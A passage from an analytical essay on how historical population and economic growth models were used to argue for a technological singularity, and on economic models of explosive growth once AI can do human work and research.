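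Even if past growth rose in separate jumps, it may not stay steady in the future. Garfinkel suggested that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice might reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That is lower than the near-certainty of Roodman's equation, and the estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs because it rests on only two jumps. Roodman himself gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

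## How the growth models were used in arguments for a singularity

The best-known early predictions of a technological singularity were based on the falling cost of computing power and only slightly on the history of population or economic output. Hanson linked the singularity to that history in 1998. Growth history became a common argument in writing about AI only around 2020, long after population had stopped following a hyperbolic curve.

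### Early predictions from computer hardware

Vinge presented his essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He based his date for greater-than-human intelligence largely on the steady improvement of hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. None of his thirty sources presents a model of population or economic growth. Kremer's paper came out five months later, but the doomsday equation had been in print for more than thirty years.

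Vinge took his historical precedent from evolution. He argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that think faster still to bring a similar jump. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither argument depends on economic growth having accelerated since farming began.

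Moravec himself estimated the computing power of the brain and asked when computers would match it. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he compared the human retina with programs that detect edges and motion, and put the retina's work at 1,000 million instructions per second. Because the brain is 100,000 times larger, he scaled this up to 100 trillion instructions per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) extended past hardware trends to predict that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue for superhuman AI by about 2033.

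The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest to the growth models. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and again in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he described technology as an evolutionary process that builds on its own products. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and later ones with the help of computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the mathematics. In it, the world economy grows exponentially and serves mainly to fund computing.

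Kurzweil considered modeling the growth of knowledge, W, with the hyperbolic equation dW/dt = W². He set it aside because it implies infinite knowledge, which he found hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He preferred an equation with a W log W term, which gives a double exponential, a curve whose exponent grows exponentially. Like the N log N growth that Ord studied, this curve stays finite on every date. Alexander's *1960* is therefore mistaken in claiming that Kurzweil expected the economy to become infinite.

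Cheaper computing does not by itself make an economy grow faster. A column in TCS Daily (2005), written under Kurzweil's influence, discussed what would follow if output per person in 2025 were more than five times its 2005 level. That would have required growth of over 8% a year, but output per person in the United States rose by less than half. The economist John Quiggin offers an explanation in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). If the price of computation halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same amount, and computing's share of the economy stays the same. Quiggin says this is roughly what happened for decades. He thinks superintelligent agents could change this, but he finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and have little effect on many others.

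### Where the two subjects met

On 23 March 1998, Bostrom announced Moravec's article on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists (*ANNOUNCEMENT*, 1998). Hanson was already questioning the article in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether progress in AI really depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he pointed out, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed up research.

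Hanson's growth paper cites Moravec and Kurzweil. After calculating that the next growth mode might double output every two weeks, Hanson admits that it is hard to see how an economy could grow so fast. He then mentions that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years, and that several observers expected computers to replace most human labour around the mid-2020s, when a desktop machine would match a brain. These predictions suggest a possible cause for the jump in growth, which he had inferred from growth history alone.

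The paper also cites von Foerster as an infamous warning against taking a model too literally. Hanson thanks Finney and Carl Feynman, who both wrote on transhumanist mailing lists, along with Sornette and the biologist Joel Cohen.

The documents show that growth history was used in 1998 to argue for a singularity, but not that it inspired the idea. The argument from growth history remained distinct from the argument from hardware even in the 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum that carried Hanson's article on the economics of the singularity. In that issue, the philosopher Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) attacked the singularity, which it described as exponential technological growth taken to its logical conclusion. This fairly describes the hardware argument, but Hanson's argument rested on jumps between exponentials.

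Later that year, Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson used farming and industry to predict what a transition to machine intelligence would be like. Yudkowsky replied that a few past transitions with mainly superficial similarities are a poor guide to machines that can redesign themselves. Bostrom relied less on the growth modes in *Superintelligence* (2014), a widely read book on AI risk. He opens with Hanson's doubling times and the two-week forecast, but says the case for a machine intelligence revolution does not depend on extrapolating economic growth.

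### Forecasts with a date

Writers in "big history", a field that treats the cosmos, life and human society as one story, have separately derived dates for a singularity from the whole history of life. In 2005 the physicist Alexander Panov published a list of 19 turning points, from the origin of life about four billion years ago to the late twentieth century. On average, each interval between turning points was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. Intervals that shrink in this way add up to a finite time, and Panov's sequence reaches its limit around 2004.

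The historian and anthropologist Andrey Korotayev reanalysed this list in 2018, along with one that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled from encyclopedias, museums and individual scientists. Kurzweil had also used Modis's list. Korotayev measured the speed of history as one divided by the number of years between successive events. This speed fits a hyperbola very closely, with a singularity in 2027 for Panov's events and 2029 for Modis's. Korotayev noted that these dates are near the one in the 1960 population equation. But he expects change to start slowing around then, which is nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil means by a singularity.

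Whoever compiles such a list chooses what counts as a major event, and recent events tend to look more important. Suppose a historian picks events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years before the time of writing, and so on. The speed of history is then exactly 2 divided by the number of years left until the time of writing. This is a perfect hyperbola with its singularity at the time of writing, so a historian who did this in 1500 would get a singularity in 1500. Panov's date of 2004, published in 2005, is what one would expect if this objection is right. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had found a similar pattern himself, suggested that it might only reflect how people remember the past. The agreement between the two lists is weak support for the pattern, because their compilers worked at about the same time and drew on much the same knowledge.

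The choice of data matters as much in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-joking blog post that dates the singularity to a specific millisecond in 2034. The post fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. For four of them, the fit keeps improving as the singularity is moved further into the future, so a straight line does at least as well. The date comes entirely from the fifth, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The post therefore concludes that human excitement is accelerating while machines improve at a steady rate.

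That conclusion doesn't follow either. One of the four measures is a test score that cannot exceed 100%, so it could not have followed a hyperbola for long. Another is the amount of text a dollar buys from a language model, but the author took its logarithm first, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. A third has only two data points. The author is unusually open about all this, though, and shows that there is no predicted singularity date without the fifth measure.

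Few of those who marked 13 November 2026 treated it as a forecast about machines. The mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, says the BBC asked her about the end of the world, and she adds in her subtitle that for once AI is not to blame. Gibbs presents the equation as a failed population forecast and doesn't mention AI. Four days later Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compared predictions of AI catastrophe with the population models of the 1970s, but didn't mention von Foerster. He thinks both use charts and simulations to make anxieties seem objective.

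Recht adds that the AI forecasts are closer to design documents, because companies are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true. For Rocha, by contrast, the doomsday curve had to fail because people respond to the size of their own population. People can work towards a forecast or try to avoid it, and the fitted curve leaves out what they will decide.

Forecasting a date for the singularity depends on stronger assumptions than any other use of the models. The equation must be right, its constants must be accurate, and the cause of past acceleration must still be operating. The figures for ancient times are too poor to determine the constants accurately, and the cause stopped operating on population in the 1960s. Roodman's median forecast of 2047 has the same weakness.

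### An answer to "that has never happened"

A more modest use of growth history is to answer people who dismiss explosive growth as unprecedented. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, needed an answer to help it decide how much to spend on the risks of AI. Since 2016, it had defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sceptics could object that output per head in the leading economies had grown by only about 2% a year for 150 years. Roodman and Davidson addressed that objection in their studies, and Davidson concluded that economic history gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

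In 2020, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra produced the organization's main estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the brain, and when someone could afford it. This is a far more elaborate version of Moravec's method. The estimate did not rely on growth history, but that history affected how much evidence Open Philanthropy would demand before taking an early date seriously.

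Karnofsky made a similar case to general readers in a series of essays in 2021. He argued that today's growth feels normal only because living memory is short. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. The growth rate must therefore change within that time, but the calculation doesn't show how soon, or whether growth will speed up or slow down.

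The argument from precedent requires only that growth rose greatly at least once, which is clear even from the poor ancient figures. Hanson's separate jumps would support it as well as Roodman's single curve. But the precedent is for a change in the growth rate, not for growth of 30% a year. World output has never grown by much more than 5% a year for as long as a decade, and the rise to that level from well under 1% took more than a century.

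Other writers draw very different conclusions from the same precedent. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution. He says it made technology unpredictable, transformed human life and was over by the end of 1918. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the economist Naudé argues that the industrial revolution began the terminal phase of human existence. He assumes that history had to pass six very improbable steps, after which the economy entered a growth spiral that he compares to cancer. Past acceleration can make future acceleration easier to believe in, but it gives little guidance on whether to expect abundance, extinction or just ordinary technological progress.

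### Evidence for a feedback that AI could restore

In his 2019 essay *1960*, Alexander argues that acceleration stopped because industrial societies turned wealth into machines instead of people, and "tractors can't invent things". This broke the feedback between population and technology. AI could restore it if money could buy more AI systems and those systems could do research. Alexander credits most of the good ideas in the essay to a conversation with Christiano.

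Alexander's history is less reliable than this argument. He attributes the feedback between people and technology to von Foerster, but the account he gives is much closer to Kremer's. He also claims that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have extended the trend and predicted infinity in the early twenty-first century. But in Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE. On a hyperbola with s = 1, a population growing at that rate in 750 BCE would reach infinity about 700 years later, so a forecaster of the time would have expected the singularity in the first century BCE.

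Alexander's distinction between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them matters more for AI today. A reader had pointed out that AI would probably help researchers long before replacing them. Alexander agreed but doubted that help would be enough for hyperbolic growth, which requires that spending more money keeps making research faster. If one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, a second need not triple it. Readers of a copy of the essay, *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, on the forum LessWrong discussed the idea, and one expected growth to return to its hyperbolic path once AI could do research as well as people.

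Karnofsky's essays illustrate the same feedback with an imaginary machine that copies people. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of output and have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. The machine makes one more copy for every ten units of output. If each copy has as many ideas as the original, output is six times its starting level in the tenth year and about 160 times in the sixteenth. Karnofsky stresses that the step from more output to more people is missing from today's economy. He acknowledges the dispute over whether past growth accelerated steadily, and thinks there is a case for explosive growth this century whichever side is right.

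Karnofsky's argument requires evidence that more researchers produce faster progress, but it doesn't require an exact growth curve. The isolated societies provide some of that evidence, although they had thousands of people rather than billions. The argument also requires AI to supply the missing link in the feedback loop, and historical data on farming societies can't show that it will. Because his argument relies less on the historical pattern, the pattern also lends it less support. Even if the feedback loop works, it may not produce a singularity, which Ord finds harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest.

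Some recent singularity claims rely on what AI has already done. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) cites six days in November 2026 when an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. These proofs are much better evidence that machines can do research than any population series is, but they do not show how much faster research becomes when AI systems produce more of it.

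*Doomsday: vrijdag 13 november 2026*, an article on the Dutch AI news site WATTBA, uses the 1960 equation to check whether a growth rate is rising or merely high. World population took 47 years to double from two billion to four billion and 48 years to double again, although on the equation's curve the second doubling should have taken about half as long as the first. If AI has restored the feedback that once accelerated growth, the doubling times of research output, and later of world product, should start to shrink.

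## Growth theory when AI can do the work of people

Since the demographic transition, extra output has mostly made people richer instead of more numerous. If AI systems could do people's work, extra output could again expand the workforce, because firms could buy more chips, electricity and robots. That would restore the feedback between population and technology, with machines in place of people.

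In the simplest version, machines can do every task involved in making goods and services. Output then no longer depends on the number of people:

Y = A·K

Here A is technology and K is capital, which now includes AI systems and robots. If people invest a share i of output and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

(dK/dt)/K = i·A − δ

In the present economy, adding more capital eventually stops raising output. Davidson gives the example of extra laptops, which are useless once there are no more people to use them. AI could replace the users, so each extra unit of capital would add as much output as the last. Output would then grow exponentially with constant technology, and at a rising rate if technology improved.

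Growth can be slow to accelerate. Suppose people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock equals two and a half years' output, so A is 0.4. If better technology raises A by 1% a year, output grows by 4%. Growth reaches 12% once A has doubled, which takes 69 years, and 28% once A has doubled again. For growth to become explosive soon, AI must either be cheap enough to raise A sharply at the start or speed up research as well.

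### Cheap machine workers

In the late 1990s Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, estimated how much difference cheap machine workers could make. His model is separate from his growth modes and deliberately cautious. Technology improves at a fixed rate, and returns diminish even when all inputs increase together, so growth always settles at a steady rate:

growth = (technology growth + labour weight × population growth + computer weight × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − capital weight − computer weight)

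Hanson gave labour a weight of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. He assumed that technology improved by 1% a year, population grew by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halved every two years. These values give growth of 4.3% a year. When computers can do human work, labour's weight is added to theirs, which rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. Wages for work that machines can do fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own capital can still grow rich.

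The result is faster exponential growth, with no singularity. The growth rate depends heavily on how fast computers get cheaper. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a more recent estimate, growth is about 37%. When Hanson also let technology improve with experience, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to rule out steady growth, and growth accelerated continually.

### When AI does the research

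In 2017 the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examined what happens when AI replaces researchers. New technology then depends on capital:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

As in Kremer's model, φ measures how past inventions affect the search for new ones.

Suppose people still make all the goods, so output is A·L with a constant number of workers, L. Ignoring wear, capital grows by i·A·L a year. Dividing this by the equation for technology gives

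dK/dA = i·L·A^(1−φ)/K

In the solution, K rises in proportion to A^(1−φ/2), so technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(φ/2). If φ is above zero, growth leads to a finite-time singularity. If φ is zero, growth is steady, and if φ is negative, growth slows.

If machines make the goods too, output is A·K. By the same method, A rises in proportion to K^(1/(2−φ)) for any φ below 2. More capital always means faster growth, so a singularity follows even if ideas are getting much harder to find, though it comes sooner when φ is larger.

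| Goods made by | Research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Done by people | Steady growth if population grows steadily and φ is below 1 |
| Machines | Technology improves at a fixed rate | Growth rises without limit, but output is finite at every date |
| People | Done by machines | Singularity if φ is above 0; slowing growth if it is below 0 |
| Machines | Done by machines | Singularity for any φ |

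Aghion and colleagues call unlimited growth rates without a singularity a Type I explosion, and a true singularity Type II.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimate that φ is about −2 for the whole US economy, so automating research alone would not produce lasting acceleration. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in a review of this literature that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

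Even when machines do everything, growth accelerates only weakly if φ is −2. The growth rate is then proportional to the fifth root of output, so output must rise 32-fold to double the growth rate, compared with about 3.5-fold in Roodman's fit to history. With φ at −2, an economy that started at 3% growth would take about 150 years to reach 30%. The equations easily produce a singularity, but it could be too distant to matter this century unless AI workers are very cheap from the start.

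Some technologies have a much higher φ. Davidson cites estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. Because these technologies make AI workers cheaper, they could drive fast growth in the number of AI workers even if φ is negative elsewhere. Davidson offers this only as a possibility.

Full automation may not be necessary either. Let a be the share of production tasks and b the share of research tasks that machines can do. If tasks can replace one another fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1, in economists' terms), there is a singularity when

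b > (1 − a)(1 − φ)

With φ = −2 and equal shares, machines would have to do more than three quarters of both kinds of task. Trammell found a mistake in one step of the original proof and supplied a correct proof.

### The odds of explosive growth

In a 2021 report, Davidson gave a probability above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth by 2100, and a probability above one third that explosive growth would follow if it did. Together, these imply a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. The better-known 10% figure is therefore a minimum, and an appendix gives his actual estimate as about 30%. He also considered stagnation highly plausible.

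The economists in a survey that Davidson consulted were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But they were reminded only of twentieth-century growth, and the survey contained nothing about advanced AI and no questions about explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. (They report Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it is his overall estimate.) In one of their models, part of output pays for research. Growth accelerates if

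1/(1−φ) + β > 1

where β measures how much output rises when people increase every input that money can buy, with technology fixed. The first term is the growth in technology that comes from a given growth in research, and it is about 0.32 for the US economy. So β must exceed 0.68, and inputs that nobody can increase, such as land, can have a weight of up to about 0.32 without preventing acceleration. Ideas getting harder to find is therefore a weak objection to acceleration as such, though it remains a good reason to expect the acceleration to be slow.

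Their most concrete calculation requires no technical progress. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, and put the price of that hardware at roughly $15,000 in 2023. If AI workers were as productive as average American workers, an economy investing 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation, growth would be only about 6%.

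The $15,000 price is too low, because it should be the cost of adding a worker. By their own hardware figures, $15,000 buys only a little over a year of an AI worker's time. Adding a worker costs about $36,000, including electricity, over the three years they expect the hardware to last. At that price, the economy would have to invest about 37% of its output, and considerably more to replace worn-out chips as well. They also cite hardware prices halving every 2.5 years, which would make up the difference in price in about three years.

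These models give little indication of when AI could do people's work. The research group Epoch AI tried to connect that timing to the economy in *GATE* (2025), an interactive model with three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of AI workers available for them. The third calculates output, some of which people invest in more AI.

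By default, GATE assumes a planner who knows the future and invests to get the most out of consumption over time. An optional setting adds uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, which would probably reduce investment. The model leaves out shortages of training data and all productivity growth unrelated to AI. Users choose how much compute full automation needs, so GATE is better for comparing scenarios than for judging how likely any of them is.

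### The tasks left to people

Automation has continued for more than a century without making growth accelerate. Davidson explains this using the example of making cheese sandwiches. If machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but people still assemble the sandwiches by hand, the speed of assembly limits production. Farming is a larger example of the same effect. Machines made food cheap, so farming became a small part of the economy and further improvements in it hardly affected total growth.

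How severe the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Take σ = 0.5, and suppose that tasks AI cannot do have a weight of 10%. Output is then

Y = 1/(0.1/N + 0.9/M)

where N is the amount of work done on the human tasks and M the amount done on all the others. Setting both to 1 today makes output 1. If AI raises M to 10, output is 5.3. If M is 100, output is 9.2. However large M becomes, output cannot exceed 10. Meanwhile, the human tasks' share of spending rises from 10% to 53% and then 92%. Economists call this shift towards whatever is slow to improve Baumol's cost disease.

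The tenfold limit holds only if no more people work on the human tasks than before. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that everyone moves to those tasks, which raises N to 10 and output to 100.

| Elasticity of substitution | Unlimited AI, workers stay out of the human tasks | Unlimited AI, everyone moves into the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times today's output | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
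| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The right column is too optimistic if workers displaced by AI, such as programmers, do poorly in the jobs that remain, such as electrical work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters even more, and economists don't know it well. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour. But firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, so those estimates probably overstate how well one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3.

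Either limit describes a one-time rise in the level of output. A tenfold rise means growth of 26% a year if it is spread over ten years, and 4.7% if it is spread over fifty. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. For the acceleration to last, AI must keep taking over the tasks that people still do.

The pace at which human tasks disappear also matters. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady, and people can keep earning about two thirds of all income while doing an ever smaller share of the tasks. This is a plausible account of the past century. If machines instead take over one percentage point of the original tasks each year, with σ = 0.5 and all workers moving to the remaining tasks, each halving of the human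 tasks multiplies output by four. The first halving takes 50 years, so output grows by 2.8% a year, but going from 10% of tasks to 5% takes only five years, so output grows by 32% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that slow automation would prevent explosive growth, as long as automation is eventually complete.

Some tasks may always stay with people because customers want a human carer, priest or athlete. Davidson replies that preferences differ, so a group willing to use machines for everything could grow explosively and eventually produce most of the world's output. This argument would show that explosive growth can happen somewhere, but a small group growing by 30% a year would take decades to dominate a large world economy.

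### Faster software and a faster economy

Jones and Tonetti make the strongest recent case against rapid acceleration. They estimate that US productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Most growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks still done by people, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, held back the rest of the economy.

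If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and output per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060, provided that machines eventually take over every task. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in this fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

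Their slow forecast depends on a doubtful measurement. They estimated how many tasks firms automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecast also extrapolates from past automation, which assumes part of the answer, because the dispute is about whether AI can take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth likewise speeds up only after AI removes the vast majority of weak links.

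Davidson has since helped build a model that gives nearly the opposite result. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in each sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

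Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, calculate that infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise total output by only about 2% with σ = 0.5, since software is about 2% of the economy. They hold everything outside software fixed, whereas in the 2026 simulation better software helps researchers improve everything else. Which result is the better guide depends on how much progress in chips, medicine or construction comes from better software. Aghion and colleagues had already noted that computing speed rose about a hundred-billionfold after the Second World War while economic growth stayed the same or slowed.

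Software research could accelerate long before the economy does. Economists measure the feedback in software research by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth among AI workers. Gains in capability alone could not sustain exponential progress, because they would not increase the number of AI researchers.

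*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else became a bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. According to the paper, AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off this feedback, but newer systems are probably getting close. The corresponding figure for the US economy as a whole is 0.32, so technology there cannot accelerate unless the number of machines also grows.

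Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% probability that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software improvement about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The order is reasonable because software may approach its maximum efficiency while the number of chip factories can still grow, but building factories takes longer than improving software.

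Faster AI progress affects the economy mainly by shortening the time until machines can do the remaining tasks. A rise in output that would have taken half a century could then happen in a decade of explosive growth. Faster progress would not raise the limit on output set by tasks that machines never learn.

### Energy, experiments, regulation and demand

Physical limits must eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, and that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they have so far. At 30% a year, output grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years and a thousandfold in just over 26. If energy and land use rose in step with output, these limits would allow a few decades of explosive growth at most. Using resources more efficiently would extend that period.

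Natural laws can also limit individual tasks. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power stations, whose efficiency is limited by thermodynamics. They add that good ideas may run out, even if AI is better at finding them. Davidson replies that the economy already depends on a huge number of tasks, and no such limit has yet stopped overall productivity growth. Even if technology reached a ceiling, output could keep growing at a rate of i·A − δ, which might be fast.

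Experiments and construction take time no matter how many AI researchers are available, so they could be a bottleneck to growth. Davidson points out that China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for four decades, that some companies grow by 30% a year, and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. The comparison with companies is weak because a growing firm can draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, and the world as a whole cannot. China is a better comparison, though it could copy existing technology. Davidson thinks it is less than 50% likely that some bottleneck of this kind prevents 30% growth, but admits that he spent little time on the question.

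Regulation could require human workers in courts and hospitals, limit large training runs or restrict the use of data. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is unlikely to block explosive growth, because governments that did so would give up enormous wealth and military power. They note that Britain banned the export of key machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans, and Britain repealed them by the 1840s. Still, the bans lasted for decades, and a similar delay could spread the gains from AI over enough time to keep growth well below 30%, even if every country eventually adopted it.

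Weak demand might also limit growth, since people may not want a hundred times as much of what machines can make. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over. They seem right that people would want that much, but people also need the income to buy it. The growth models discussed here assume that people consume or invest everything the economy produces, so they cannot show whether falling wages would leave goods unsold. GATE also leaves out how spending patterns change as people grow richer.

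### With and without the hyperbola

Davidson distinguishes two arguments for explosive growth, one based on long-run history and the other on models of modern growth. The historical argument is much weaker if the growth rate jumped once around the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel suggests. Its predicted dates are also doubtful. When Davidson made Roodman's model start from the actual recent growth rate, the predicted date of explosive growth moved back by about 40 years.

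One of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates also depends on history. Growth rates have risen roughly thirtyfold since farming began, and they count one bottleneck in that rise, when population stopped growing in response to higher output. From this they infer a 40% chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth rates rise a further tenfold. They sensibly give this figure less weight than their models, since it rests on a single bottleneck.

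The equation Y = A·K, Hanson's 45% growth, the price of an AI worker and the tenfold limit in the bottleneck example all depend on modern prices, investment rates and assumptions about what machines can do, not on ancient population figures. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore find the basic case persuasive even if their theory of growth describes economic history badly.

The historical curve could still inform estimates of how strong the feedback is. Kremer's fit to population requires a higher φ than modern US data suggest, or larger benefits from having many researchers, and either would make growth accelerate faster after full automation. Because the ancient figures are so poor, forecasts of AI's effects should rely more on the modern estimates.

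## What has been measured of AI's effect on growth

If machines are beginning to restore the feedback that population once supplied, the effect should eventually appear in economic statistics. The economist Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for this. He concluded that the economy was not near a singularity, by which he meant a period in which progress in computing makes growth rise sharply and keep rising. In an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017) put the threshold at growth of 20% a year, somewhat below Davidson's 30%.

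### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software), and the capital improves at a steady, rapid rate. Output then grows at the rate

growth = α × (improvement in capital + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. If firms can easily replace labour with capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), α rises towards 1. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy itself produces, so growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero, and better computers eventually stop adding to growth.

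Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between the two of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, even though workers' share of income falls to almost nothing. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

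The tests check whether the economy is moving as the model predicts. The table gives the 2017 draft's results and the position in 2026. The draft used US data that mostly end around 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous; elasticity close to 1 | No reliable current estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | No; it peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
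| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but 80% only around 2100 | Still rising on its old trend |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No; the ratio was falling slowly | Disputed as a test |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but more than 100 years away | Software and research share still rising on its old trend |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Some unmeasured benefit, but small |

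In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus therefore extended the recent rise in capital's share, about half a percentage point a year, until it reached 80%. Because his own model reaches that threshold by acceleration, a straight line is a strange way to date it, and his "100 years or more" shows only that the economy was far from the threshold. Commenters on the published version, in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, list two further tests, which are that capital other than computers should become very cheap and that wage growth should speed up. Capital prices were falling slowly, however, and wage growth was slowing.

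Most of the 2026 column comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve US indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. The lab dropped his test of the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise or fall. That seems right, because when machines do all the work, output is A·K and the ratio is 1/A, which falls as technology improves.

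In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Output, productivity and total energy use were neutral. Electricity generation and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, were mild evidence. In an earlier version, the lab had rated interest rates neutral.

The two "strong" ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than they sound. To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A result above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence. An indicator can therefore get the top rating just by continuing an old upward trend, as the lab says both of these do. Both were already rising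 when Nordhaus put the singularity a century away. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

### World output and American productivity

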